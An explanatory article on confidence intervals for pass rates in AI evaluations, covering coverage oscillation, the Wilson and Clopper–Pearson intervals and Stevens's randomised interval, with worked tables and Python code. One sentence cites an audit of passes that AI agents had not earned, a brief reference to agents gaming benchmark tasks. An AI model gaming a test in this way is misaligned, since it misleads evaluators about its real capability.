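# Randomised confidence intervals in published AI evaluation reports: the Stevens interval and the reader who cannot repeat the draw

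## Confidence intervals for a pass rate, and why their coverage oscillates

When evaluators test an AI system on a set of tasks and mark each result as a pass or a fail, the share of passes estimates how often the system would succeed on tasks of that kind. A confidence interval is a range printed beside the estimate to show how far chance alone may have moved it. An interval with a nominal level of 95% should contain the true rate in 95% of evaluations. For pass/fail data, no ordinary interval does so exactly. It contains the true rate either more or less often than that, depending on what the rate is, which nobody knows. In 1950 the statistician W. L. Stevens published an interval that removes this error by adding a random number to the count of passes, so two analysts with the same results can print different intervals. Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends first on the size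 and source of the error in ordinary intervals.

### The binomial model and the meaning of 95%

Write p for the pass rate, the unknown probability that the system succeeds on a test from the population of interest. (If the evaluator is counting failures, p is the failure rate and the mathematics stays the same.) The evaluator runs n tests and counts x passes. If every test has the same probability p of a pass, and the result of one test carries no information about the others, then the count X follows the binomial distribution:

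$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x}$$

With ten tests and p = 0.3, for example, the chance of exactly three passes is 0.267 and the chance of none is 0.028.

The randomness in this statistical model can come from the choice of prompts rather than from the system being tested. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in text written by language models, ran its models at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove random choice from their output. It still reports intervals, because a different seed would have selected a different 180 prompts.

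Independence is the assumption more likely to fail. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage will tend to fail them together. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated clusters of this kind. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Stevens's random draw does not correct for this dependence. Everything below assumes the binomial model.

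Coverage is the probability, over repetitions of the whole procedure, that the interval contains p. It describes the method, but people regularly take it to describe a single interval. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists among common fallacies the belief that a particular printed 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. The printed interval either contains the true value or does not. The 95% is how often such intervals would contain it over very many studies, if all the assumptions behind them held. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the error to confusing what an analyst knows before seeing the data with what the analyst knows afterwards. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found the error in every population that researchers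 had studied, including people with long experience and substantial education.

### Three standard intervals

Most textbooks teach the Wald interval, which rests on a normal approximation. With p̂ = x/n for the observed share of passes, and z = 1.96 for a nominal level of 95%, it is

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The square root estimates the standard deviation of p̂, using the observed share in place of the true one. If the system passes none or all of the tests, this estimate is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

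Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 keeps the normal approximation and drops the pretence. It consists of every rate p for which p̂ lies within z standard deviations of p, where the standard deviation is the one that p itself implies, √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving the resulting quadratic gives

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

This interval never leaves the range from 0 to 1, and it keeps a positive width when x is 0 or n.

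Clopper and Pearson (1934) used no approximation at all. Their interval runs from p_L to p_U, the solutions of

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = \alpha/2, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = \alpha/2$$

where 1 − α is the nominal level, with p_L = 0 when x = 0 and p_U = 1 when x = n. The upper endpoint is thus the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of just 2.5%, and the lower endpoint is its mirror image for high counts. Software finds both from the beta distribution: p_L is the α/2 quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and p_U is the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

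Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, tabulated the Clopper–Pearson intervals for ten tests. Here they are beside the other two:

| Passes out of 10 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.278 | 0 to 0.308 |
| 1 | −0.086 to 0.286 | 0.018 to 0.404 | 0.0025 to 0.445 |
| 2 | −0.048 to 0.448 | 0.057 to 0.510 | 0.025 to 0.556 |
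| 3 | 0.016 to 0.584 | 0.108 to 0.603 | 0.067 to 0.652 |
| 4 | 0.096 to 0.704 | 0.168 to 0.687 | 0.122 to 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.190 to 0.810 | 0.237 to 0.763 | 0.187 to 0.813 |

For six to ten passes, take the row for 10 − x and subtract both endpoints from 1.

Statisticians often call the Clopper–Pearson interval "exact", which is misleading because its binomial probabilities are exact but its coverage is only guaranteed to be at least the nominal level. For a fixed true rate p, a 95% interval lies wholly below p only when the probability of a count that low or lower is under 2.5%. The counts that put the interval below p therefore have a combined probability under 2.5%, and the same holds for the counts that put it above p. Because counts are whole numbers, the analyst cannot include part of the next count to bring each probability up to 2.5%, so the interval nearly always misses p less than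 5% of the time.

### Where the oscillation comes from

A set of n tests has only n + 1 possible pass counts, so a fixed rule can produce only n + 1 different intervals. The coverage at a pass rate p is the sum of the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain p.

With ten tests and a true pass rate of 0.30, the Clopper–Pearson intervals for zero to six passes contain 0.30. The interval for seven passes starts at 0.348, so it excludes the true rate. Coverage is therefore the probability of six or fewer passes, which is 0.989.

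As the true rate p rises slowly, the marked counts stay the same and their total probability drifts down, reaching 0.9875 at p = 0.308, the upper endpoint of the interval for zero passes. Once p exceeds that endpoint, the interval for zero passes no longer contains it. The probability of zero passes at this rate is 0.025, so coverage drops from 0.9875 to 0.9625. It then stays close to 0.96 until p reaches 0.348, the lower endpoint of the interval for seven passes. The probability of seven passes there is 0.020, so coverage jumps from 0.961 to 0.981. This pattern, called coverage oscillation, continues across the whole range, with coverage jumping up or down by P(X = x) each time p crosses an endpoint of the interval for x and drifting smoothly in between.

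Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, state that noticeable oscillation is unavoidable for any procedure without randomisation. Nor can such a procedure have exactly the right coverage over any range of rates. Suppose its coverage were exactly 0.95 over some range, however short, with no interval endpoint inside it. Coverage over that range is the sum of P(X = x) over a fixed set of counts, so each count has a weight of either 0 or 1. But the n + 1 binomial probabilities are linearly independent functions of p and add up to 1, so they can only combine to give a constant 0.95 if every count has a weight of 0.95. The Stevens interval avoids this restriction because the same count can produce an interval that contains p on some random draws and not on others.

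The coverage of all three intervals oscillates, but around very different levels. If the true rate is 0.05 and the evaluator runs ten tests, the Clopper–Pearson interval covers the true rate with probability 0.988, the Wilson interval with probability 0.914, and the Wald interval with probability 0.40. The Wald interval's coverage is so low because 60% of such evaluations end with zero passes, which produces an interval of zero width at zero. Brown and colleagues attribute the Wald interval's error to two sources, the discreteness of the count and the skewness of the binomial distribution. A better formula can correct for the skewness, but no fixed rule can eliminate the error caused by discreteness.

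### How slowly the error fades

For middling pass rates, the oscillation has little practical importance once there are a few hundred tests. An endpoint of a 95% interval lies about 1.96 standard deviations from the count that produced it. Under the normal approximation, a single count at that distance has a probability of about 0.058 divided by the standard deviation, √(np(1 − p)). At p = 0.5 with 100 tests, the jumps in coverage are therefore about 0.012. Halving them takes four times as many tests.

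By the same formula, the jumps in coverage are larger when p is near 0 or 1, because p(1 − p) is small there. At p = 0.01, the evaluator needs about 2,500 tests to make the jumps as small as they are with 100 tests at p = 0.5.

The best-known examples are from Brown and colleagues, who calculated exact coverage for the Wald interval and found that "lucky" and "unlucky" sample sizes can be adjacent. With a true rate of 0.5, coverage is 0.951 at n = 17 but 0.904 at n = 18. It is still only 0.919 at n = 40, which comfortably meets the usual textbook condition that np and n(1 − p) be at least 5 or 10. With n = 100, coverage is 0.952 if the true rate is 0.106 and 0.911 if it is 0.107. Coverage drops because the interval for six passes ends at 0.1065, so it contains the first rate but not the second.

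Their most extreme example has a true rate of 0.005, like those found when factories count defective parts. Coverage climbs steadily with the number of tests to 0.945 at n = 591, then falls to 0.792 at n = 592. As in the ten-test example, the drop occurs because one outcome's interval no longer includes the true rate. The upper end of the interval for a single defect just reaches 0.005 at 591 tests, but is only 0.004997 at 592. Samples with exactly one defect, which have a probability of 0.153, therefore no longer count towards coverage. Coverage recovers to 0.948 at n = 953 and drops to 0.852 at n = 954. It drops again at 1,279, 1,583 and 1,876 tests, the last time to 0.898.

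The Wilson interval's coverage is far steadier over most of the range, but it dips when the true pass rate is near zero, and more data doesn't remove the dip. With ten tests, the interval for one pass begins at 0.0179. If the true rate is just below that, only the interval for zero passes contains it, and coverage is 0.835. If the true rate is just above, the interval for one pass contains it too, and coverage is 0.987. Brown and colleagues show that for every n there is a dip near p = 0.1765/n, and that coverage there tends to 0.838 as n grows. A larger test set moves the dip closer to zero without making it shallower, because for very rare events the distribution of the count depends almost entirely on the expected count, np. In large samples, the Wilson interval's worst coverage is 0.92 if the expected count is at least 1, and 0.936 if it is at least 5. The corresponding Wald figures are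 0.860 and 0.870.

The Clopper–Pearson interval errs in the other direction when the true pass rate is near 0 or 1, covering it too often. With ten tests, the upper endpoint is never below 0.308, so if the true rate is lower than that, the interval can miss it only by lying entirely above it. As Agresti and Min point out, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval then exceeds 97.5%. With five tests or fewer, coverage exceeds 97.5% at every rate between 0 and 1.

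### Small test sets and extreme rates in AI evaluation

AI evaluations often fall in the region where these errors are largest. MMLU has thousands of items, but tests of advanced abilities tend to be small because experts must write and label each item. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. Among the benchmarks they list, AIME has 15 competition problems, MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning contests, and LiveBench averaged 55 examples per task. FrontierMath has around 300 mathematics problems, but they fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. When a report gives a rate for each category, the n behind each rate is very small, whatever the size of the whole benchmark.

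Extreme rates are just as common, because serious failures are rare in a well-behaved system and strong systems pass nearly everything on an older benchmark. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of passes that AI agents had not earned, covers 29 relatively small cohorts of tasks, with many observed rates close to zero. For one small model, *LatentMD* gives a failure rate of 0.0% under one set of conditions and 98.3% under another.

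Bowyer and colleagues tested the normal approximation by simulating evaluations in which they knew the true pass rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. On each dataset they computed intervals at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%. They repeated the experiment with five different seeds, and the coverage figures varied by about a thousandth. Intervals from the normal approximation (Wald intervals) covered the true rate less often than their nominal levels, as did bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal levels at all four sizes, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. They found Clopper–Pearson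 intervals too wide.

The 2.5-point shortfall comes from an average coverage of 92.5% over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, but an evaluator has one system with one rate. At p = 0.05 and 100 questions, the Wald interval covers the truth with a probability of 0.877. Averaging also makes the better intervals look more reliable, because peaks in the coverage curve cancel the dips. Bowyer and colleagues also checked fixed rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 and found much the same pattern, though none of those rates is close enough to 0 or 1 to show Wilson's deepest dip at their sample sizes of 10, 30 and 100. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a comparison that reports minimum coverage, the worst single case, alongside the usual averages, and also recommends Wilson for pass/fail data.

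The Wilson interval has become a common choice in AI evaluation papers, but some of the claims for it are too generous. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its lowest coverage is 0.89, at 11 tests and a true rate of 0.95. With the same 11 tests and a true rate of 0.984, coverage is about 0.84. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, recommends Wilson on the grounds that its coverage stays close to nominal with as few as three runs of a task and success rates near 0 or 1. With three runs and a true rate of 0.06, its coverage is 0.83.

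The LatentMD result of no failures in about 180 prompts has a Wilson interval from 0 to 2.1%. At that sample size, coverage dips at a true failure rate just under one in a thousand. If that were the model's real rate, about 16% of repetitions would produce at least one failure, and each of those would give an interval entirely above the true rate.

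## Computing the Stevens interval step by step

Stevens's random number lets the analyst include only a fraction of the observed count's probability, which the Clopper–Pearson method does not allow. Over many evaluations, each endpoint of a 95% interval then falls on the wrong side of the true value exactly 2.5% of the time.

### The equations and the search

Suppose a system passes x of n tests. The analyst draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the results. The upper endpoint p_U and the lower endpoint p_L are the solutions of

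$$P(X < x \mid p_U) + u\,P(X = x \mid p_U) = \alpha/2$$

$$P(X > x \mid p_L) + (1-u)\,P(X = x \mid p_L) = \alpha/2$$

Setting u = 1 in the first equation gives the Clopper–Pearson upper endpoint, and setting u = 0 in the second gives the Clopper–Pearson lower endpoint. Setting u = 1/2 in both gives the mid-p interval, which needs no draw.

The equations are easier to understand if the draw is treated as part of the data. *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability* (Kabaila, 2013) adds the draw U to the count X and treats the sum, Z = X + U, as the observation. Z can take any value between 0 and n + 1, so its distribution has no jumps. Adding U preserves the order of the counts, because every value of Z that comes from three passes is below every value that comes from four. The Stevens interval is the ordinary equal-tailed interval based on Z.

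In general the equations have no closed solution, but a computer solves them easily. Write G(p) for the left side of the first equation at a candidate rate p:

$$G(p) = P(X < x \mid p) + u\,P(X = x \mid p) = (1-u)\,P(X \le x-1 \mid p) + u\,P(X \le x \mid p)$$

The left side of the second equation is 1 − G(p), so the upper endpoint is where G equals α/2 and the lower endpoint is where G equals 1 − α/2. G falls as p rises, which is all that a bisection search requires. The procedure is:

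1. Count the passes x and draw u.
2. Start with the range from 0 to 1 and compute G at its midpoint. If G is above α/2, keep the upper half of the range; otherwise keep the lower half.
3. Repeat until the range is as narrow as the report's precision demands. Its midpoint is p_U. Twenty halvings narrow it to less than a millionth.
4. Run the same search with 1 − α/2 in place of α/2 to find p_L.

In Python:

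```python
from scipy.stats import binom

def stevens(x, n, u, alpha=0.05):
    def G(p):
        return (1 - u) * binom.cdf(x - 1, n, p) + u * binom.cdf(x, n, p)

    def solve(target):
        lo, hi = 0.0, 1.0
        for _ in range(50):
            mid = (lo + hi) / 2
            if G(mid) > target:
                lo = mid
            else:
                hi = mid
        return (lo + hi) / 2

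    return solve(1 - alpha / 2), solve(alpha / 2)
```

At the extreme counts an equation may have no solution, and the analyst needs a rule. For a 95% interval the cases are:

| Count | Draw | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | u up to 0.975 | The lower endpoint is 0 |
| x = 0 | u below 0.025 | The upper endpoint is also 0, so the interval is a single point |
| x = n | u above 0.025 | The upper endpoint is 1 |
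| x = n | u above 0.975 | The lower endpoint is also 1 |

The code doesn't need to handle these cases separately, because the search reaches the correct end of the range, up to rounding.

### Four passes out of ten

Take ten tests, four passes and a nominal level of 95%. With u = 1/2, the search for the upper endpoint begins at 0.5, where G is 0.274. That is far above 0.025, so the endpoint is higher. At 0.75, G is 0.012, which is too low. At 0.625 it is 0.083, which is too high again. The search settles at 0.709. Here are the intervals for three draws, with Clopper–Pearson for comparison:

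| Draw | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0.122 to 0.652 | 0.530 |
| u = 1/2 | 0.142 to 0.709 | 0.567 |
| u = 1 | 0.187 to 0.738 | 0.551 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.122 to 0.738 | 0.616 |

A larger draw u raises both endpoints and changes the interval's width only a little. The extreme rows consist of Clopper–Pearson endpoints for neighbouring counts. The upper endpoint at u = 0 is the one for three passes, and the lower endpoint at u = 1 is the one for five passes. The interval for four passes and u = 1 is the same as the interval for five passes and u = 0, as it should be if x + u is the real observation.

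Whatever the draw, the Stevens interval lies within the Clopper–Pearson interval. At any candidate rate, P(X < x) + u·P(X = x) is at most P(X ≤ x), the Clopper–Pearson expression. As the candidate rate rises, the Stevens expression therefore falls to 2.5% at the same rate or a lower one, so its upper endpoint is no higher than Clopper–Pearson's. The same argument with the tails exchanged shows that its lower endpoint is no lower.

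An analyst could use a different draw for each endpoint. Kabaila considers using 1 − u for the lower endpoint, which leaves the error in each tail and the expected length unchanged but makes the endpoints move in opposite directions. For four passes out of ten, the interval would range from 0.187–0.652 to the full Clopper–Pearson interval, with widths from 0.465 to 0.616. Readers take width as a measure of precision, and it could differ by up to a third for identical data. Kabaila sees no advantage in this method, and using the same draw for both endpoints is the better rule.

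### Conflicting conventions in published formulas

Anyone who copies a formula from the literature needs to check which endpoint uses the random number and which uses one minus that number. Thulin (2014), in *On split sample and randomized confidence intervals for binomial proportions*, multiplies P(X = x) by ν₁ in the equation for the lower endpoint and by 1 − ν₁ in the equation for the upper one, so his ν₁ is 1 − u. With four passes out of ten, a random number close to 1 gives an interval of about 0.187 to 0.738 under the convention used here, and about 0.122 to 0.652 under his. Both are valid Stevens intervals, but a reader who recomputes one with the other's convention will think somebody has made a mistake.

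A subtler error can arise from the definitions in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024). The paper defines a one-sided bound in each direction, and both definitions multiply P(X = x) by the random number w. Each bound is correct by itself, but an analyst who combines them using the same w gets the version with opposite draws, whose width varies so much.

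*The Shortest Clopper–Pearson Randomized Confidence Interval for Binomial Probability* (Zieliński, 2017) defines a different interval that also uses a uniform draw. It divides the 5% error unequally between the tails to minimise the length. Zieliński's theorem guarantees coverage of at least the nominal level, whereas the Stevens interval's coverage equals the nominal level. His worked example is a poor test case for software. For 3 successes in 20 trials and a draw of 0.0102, he prints 0.0184 to 0.2898, but his equation puts the upper endpoint at about 0.35. The closing lines of his printed program mistakenly pass x to the function where the equation has x + 1, which reproduces the 0.2898. The Stevens interval for the same count and draw is 0.032 to 0.318. Zieliński sensibly insists that the final report include the drawn value.

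### Why the coverage is exact

Let p now be the true pass rate, strictly between 0 and 1, and consider the value of G at p:

$$W = P(X < x \mid p) + u\,P(X = x \mid p)$$

Before the evaluation, x and u are both random, so W is too. The proof consists of showing that W is uniform between 0 and 1.

Lay the probabilities of the n + 1 counts end to end along a line from 0 to 1. The count k occupies a segment that starts at P(X < k) and has length P(X = k). The evaluation produces the count k with a probability equal to the length of that segment, and the draw then places W at a uniformly random point within it. For any w in the segment of k,

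$$P(W \le w) = P(X < k) + P(X = k)\cdot\frac{w - P(X < k)}{P(X = k)} = w$$

which is the definition of a uniform variable.

G falls as its argument rises, and the upper endpoint is where G equals α/2. If G is already below α/2 at the true rate, the upper endpoint is below the true rate and the interval misses it. This happens exactly when W < α/2, which has probability α/2. By the same reasoning, the lower endpoint is above the true rate exactly when W > 1 − α/2, which also has probability α/2. The two errors cannot occur together, so coverage is 1 − α for every n and every p between 0 and 1.

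Ten tests with a true rate of 0.30, where Clopper–Pearson coverage is 0.989, show how the draw removes the excess. Like the Clopper–Pearson interval, the Stevens interval always misses this rate after seven or more passes, but it also misses on some draws after two other counts:

| Passes | Probability | Share of draws whose interval contains 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 11.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 0.924 | 100% |
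| 6 | 0.037 | 60.8% |
| 7 to 10 | 0.011 | 0% |

Multiplying each probability by its share and adding the products gives 0.950. If p changes slightly, the shares for zero and six passes change enough to keep the total at 0.950.

The coverage guarantee holds over repetitions of both the tests and the draw. If every analyst used u = 0.3, the interval would again depend only on the test results, and its coverage would oscillate as the true success rate varied.

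Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, checked the one-sided version on AI systems that control simulated robot arms after learning from human demonstrations. They changed the colours of objects or surroundings in five tasks and ran each system 1,000 times to establish its success rate in the altered setting. They then computed 100 lower bounds per task, each from 40 new runs. The 95% bounds held in 97, 94, 90, 97 and 96 cases out of 100, or 94.8% overall. With 100 bounds per task, chance alone moves each task's figure by about two points. The experiment would therefore reveal a programming error but could not distinguish 95% from 94%, so the claim of 95% depends on the proof.

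### In what sense the interval is optimal

The strongest result concerns one-sided bounds, where the report gives only an upper or only a lower limit and the whole 5% goes into one tail. Lehmann and Romano (2022), in *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests*, illustrate the binomial upper bound with the probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus. The bound from X + U is "uniformly most accurate", meaning that for any true rate p and any higher, false rate p′, no upper bound with a confidence level of at least 95% has a smaller chance of lying at or above p′. This holds among all such bounds, including those that cover the true rate more than 95% of the time and those that use randomness in some other way.

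The theorem requires higher counts to be stronger evidence for higher rates, which is true of the binomial distribution. It also requires a statistic with a continuous distribution. A count is discrete, but adding the random draw U makes the distribution continuous, so the theorem applies. Voráček reaches the same conclusion by treating the bound as a test between two candidate rates. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the most powerful test of that kind, and using the randomised bound amounts to performing that test.

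For lower bounds, Vincent and colleagues measure the advantage by shortage, which is how far a bound falls below the true rate, or zero if the bound is above it. A uniformly most accurate bound has the smallest expected shortage at every true rate. With 50 runs and 95% confidence, its largest expected shortage over all rates is 0.118.

Whether a two-sided Stevens interval is optimal depends on how the analyst limits the chance of error. If it must be at most 2.5% in each tail, the interval is optimal because its two bounds are. *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests* shows that such an interval minimises the expected value of any loss that is the sum of a penalty for a lower endpoint too far below the truth and a penalty for an upper endpoint too far above it. If the analyst limits only the total chance of error to 5%, another interval may do better.

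One such alternative is the unbiased interval that Blyth and Hutchinson tabulated in 1960. An interval is unbiased if no false rate has a higher chance of being inside it than the true rate does. Among unbiased intervals, theirs has the lowest chance of containing any given false rate. It too depends only on X + U. TRI-ML's *Mathematical Background*, which documents the software of Vincent and colleagues, states that the interval contains a candidate rate p₀ if X + U lies between two cut-offs that depend on p₀. The formulas for the cut-offs amount to two requirements. If p₀ is the true rate, X + U must fall between the cut-offs with probability exactly 95%, and the average count when it does must equal np₀, the overall average. The Stevens interval replaces the second requirement with a probability of 2.5% in each tail.

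The two rules agree at p₀ = 1/2, where the binomial distribution is symmetric, and generally disagree elsewhere. Inverting the most powerful unbiased test gives the interval of Blyth and Hutchinson, although Thulin describes the Stevens interval this way. Away from 1/2, the Stevens interval usually contains some false rate near the true rate slightly more often than it contains the true rate itself, because its tails are equal.

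The distinction matters to anyone who uses binomial_cis, which TRI-ML presents as the first open-source implementation of methods from the mid-twentieth century. Its two-sided intervals are the unbiased ones. According to TRI-ML's *API Documentation*, the main function randomises by default and has no argument for supplying the draw, but the functions for the two-sided endpoints accept the count with the random number already added. An analyst could assemble an equal-tailed interval from two calls for one-sided bounds at 97.5%, but the calls would make separate draws and produce the unstable width that Kabaila warns against, so the short program above is safer for computing a Stevens interval.

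### Zero failures in 100 tests

Evaluators often want an upper bound on a failure rate after seeing no failures at all. Let p be the failure rate, with x = 0 and n = 100. For a one-sided 95% bound the equation is

$$u\,(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_U = 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{u}\right)^{1/100}$$

for draws above 0.05. The bound depends heavily on luck:

| Draw | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
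|---|---|
| u = 1 | 2.95% |
| u = 1/2 | 2.28% |
| u = 0.1 | 0.69% |
| u up to 0.05 | 0 |

The first row is the Clopper–Pearson bound. About one draw in seven gives a bound below 1%, and one in twenty gives a bound of zero. Taken at face value, a bound of zero means the system never fails, which 100 tests cannot show.

When u is below 0.05, no failure rate satisfies the equation, so strictly the set of rates compatible with the data is empty. *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests* replaces the empty set with the single point 0. This keeps the confidence level and does not reduce accuracy, since it adds no incorrect rate above 0 to the set. According to the same chapter, analysts usually avoid the draw in practice by using the Clopper–Pearson bound.

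Exact coverage depends on these strange bounds. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%. The chance of no failures in 100 tests is then 0.366. With one or more failures, the bound is at least 2.95%, so it can miss the true rate only when there are no failures. For an overall error rate of 5%, it must miss in 0.05/0.366, or 13.7%, of those cases. These are the "one in seven" draws that give a bound below 1%. At this sample size, the Clopper–Pearson bound would never miss a true rate below 2.95%.

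Voráček's application has the same feature at the other end of the scale. Randomised smoothing defends a classifier against manipulated inputs by having it label many noisy copies of an input and taking the most common answer. The largest manipulation it can certify as harmless depends on a lower bound for the probability of that answer. With 100 copies and an error rate of 0.1%, the Clopper–Pearson bound cannot exceed 0.93 even if all 100 labels agree, and its coverage is 100% for every true probability above that. The randomised bound can go higher, and Voráček uses it to certify larger manipulations.

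The two-sided interval can exclude a failure rate of zero even when no test failed. With no failures in 100 tests and u = 0.99, for example, the 95% Stevens interval runs from 0.015% to 3.61%. With no failures, the interval excludes zero whenever u exceeds 0.975. If the true failure rate were zero, every evaluation would produce the same data, and an interval based on the data alone would cover zero either always or never. The lower endpoint is meant to be too high 2.5% of the time, and here only the draw can produce those errors. Likewise, when a system passes every test, one draw in forty gives an interval that excludes a pass rate of 100%.

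These results have a probability of only a few percent, but an evaluator who gets one has to report it to follow the procedure. Redrawing, or excluding extreme values of u beforehand, makes the draw non-uniform, so the coverage is no longer exact.

### How far the draw moves the endpoints

For counts away from 0 and n, the draw's effect is moderate and shrinks as the number of tests grows. Thulin measured how far the upper endpoint moves between the lowest draw and the highest. With two passes in ten tests, it moves 0.111, or 23% of the interval's average length over all draws. With 40 passes in 200 tests, it moves 0.005, or 4.5% of the average length.

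Thulin's first figure can be read off the Clopper–Pearson table for ten tests. The upper endpoint slides from the Clopper–Pearson value for one pass, 0.445, to the value for two, 0.556. In general the draw can move an endpoint by the difference that one extra pass would make, which is roughly 1/n. The length of the interval shrinks only with the square root of n. Under the normal approximation, the ratio of the two for a 95% interval is

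$$\frac{1}{3.92\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

This gives 4.5% for 40 passes in 200 tests, which agrees with Thulin, and 1.6% for 500 passes in 1,000. If two analysts draw independently, their endpoints differ on average by about a third of the full range.

When failures are so rare that none appears, running more tests shrinks the range of possible bounds but does not reduce the draw's proportional effect. After zero failures in n tests, the one-sided bound is close to ln(20u)/n, so it can lie anywhere from zero to about 3/n. With 1,000 tests, it is 0.30% at u = 1, 0.23% at u = 1/2 and 0 for draws up to 0.05, which are the same proportions as with 100 tests.

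Whether the endpoint's movement matters also depends on how close the endpoint is to a threshold. Vincent and colleagues tested a real robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 runs when another red object was in view, and in 38 of 50 when the added objects were of other colours. They report 95% lower bounds of 0.035 and 0.641. Depending on the draw, the first could have been anything from 0.028 to 0.040, and the second anything from 0.640 to 0.662. Solving the equation for the draws behind the reported bounds gives about 0.7 and 0.04. Their example requirement is a 60% success rate, which 38 successes meet on every draw. If the requirement had been 65%, whether the robot passed would have depended on the draw.

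## What the random draw gains over intervals that need none

The random draw in the Stevens interval can decide whether a robot passes or fails, but it also makes the interval shorter than the Clopper–Pearson interval, by about 12% on average at ten tests, with the same coverage guarantee. The Stevens interval has steadier coverage than the best approximate intervals but is no shorter.

### Mid-p and Jeffreys intervals

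The mid-p interval, which Thulin credits to Lancaster (1961), is the Stevens interval with the draw fixed at 1/2, so it always counts half the probability of the observed result. Its coverage still oscillates, but around a level closer to 95% than the Clopper–Pearson interval's.

The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the pass rate p as uncertain. The analyst starts from a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution for p, which gives a little extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. After x passes in n tests, the distribution becomes Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2), and the interval runs from its 2.5% to its 97.5% quantile. By convention, the lower endpoint is 0 when x = 0 and the upper endpoint is 1 when x = n. For four passes out of ten, this gives 0.153 to 0.696, slightly narrower than the mid-p interval of 0.142 to 0.709.

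The two intervals are similar because Jeffreys takes both endpoints from the beta distribution halfway between the two that Clopper–Pearson uses, which has much the same effect as counting half the probability of the observed result.

### A guarantee, or coverage close to 95%

Some evaluators need a guarantee that a 95% interval's coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate. A developer who must show that a failure rate is below a legal limit needs this guarantee. Other evaluators want coverage near 95% for most rates and will accept a little less at some in exchange for a shorter interval.

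This comparison uses exact calculations for ten tests and averages over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. All eleven possible counts are then equally likely, so the average expected length is the mean of the eleven interval lengths. For the Stevens interval, each length is first averaged over the random draw.

| Interval, n = 10 | Lowest coverage | Average coverage | Average expected length |
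|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.508 |
| Mid-p | 0.927 | 0.968 | 0.461 |
| Modified Wilson | 0.916 | 0.959 | 0.442 |
| Jeffreys | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.432 |
| Wilson | 0.835 | 0.954 | 0.435 |
| Stevens | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.448 |

The modified Wilson interval corrects the dips in the Wilson interval's coverage near 0 and 1. It moves the lower endpoint down from 0.018 to 0.005 for one pass in ten, and from 0.057 to 0.036 for two. For nine or eight passes, it moves the upper endpoint up by the same amounts.

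Only Clopper–Pearson and Stevens meet the first aim, and Stevens is clearly the better of the two on these measures. Its advantage in length is larger when the true rate is extreme. At a true rate of 0.05, the expected length is 0.304 for Stevens, 18% less than the 0.370 for Clopper–Pearson.

For a rate near 0.5, a Clopper–Pearson interval needs about 57 tests to match the expected length of a Stevens interval from 50, and about 110 to match one from 100. At 1,000 tests, it needs about 3% more. An evaluator whose tests cost a few cents each can run the extra tests instead of using a random draw.

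An evaluator can also shorten the interval without a draw and keep the guarantee. Kabaila points out that limiting only the total error allows other fixed intervals, such as the one Blaker published in 2000. The error at each endpoint then has no separate limit, which matters to a reader who cares about only one of them.

For the second aim, the case for a draw is much weaker. In *Comment*, a response to Geyer and Meeden's paper on randomised intervals, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2005) compared the modified Wilson interval with two randomised ones. They calculated that the Wilson interval's average coverage at ten tests was 0.959. For every sample size from 5 to 20, it was shorter on average than the randomised interval obtained by inverting the uniformly most powerful unbiased (UMPU) test. They saw "no point in using randomized procedures".

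This result is for the UMPU interval, the unbiased one that Blyth and Hutchinson tabulated, and does not necessarily hold for the Stevens interval. The table suggests that it does hold at ten tests, but only narrowly, with 0.442 for modified Wilson and 0.448 for Stevens.

The other randomised interval that Brown and colleagues compared was Pratt's, from 1961, which has the shortest average expected length of any 95% interval. For each candidate rate, it accepts the most probable counts until their total probability reaches 95%, using the draw to include the last count only part of the time. Brown and colleagues found it shorter than the UMPU interval by 0.065 at five tests and 0.025 at ten, and the modified Wilson interval was only slightly longer than Pratt's. They argue that anyone who insists on exact coverage and cares most about length should prefer Pratt's interval, although its set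 of accepted rates can have gaps.

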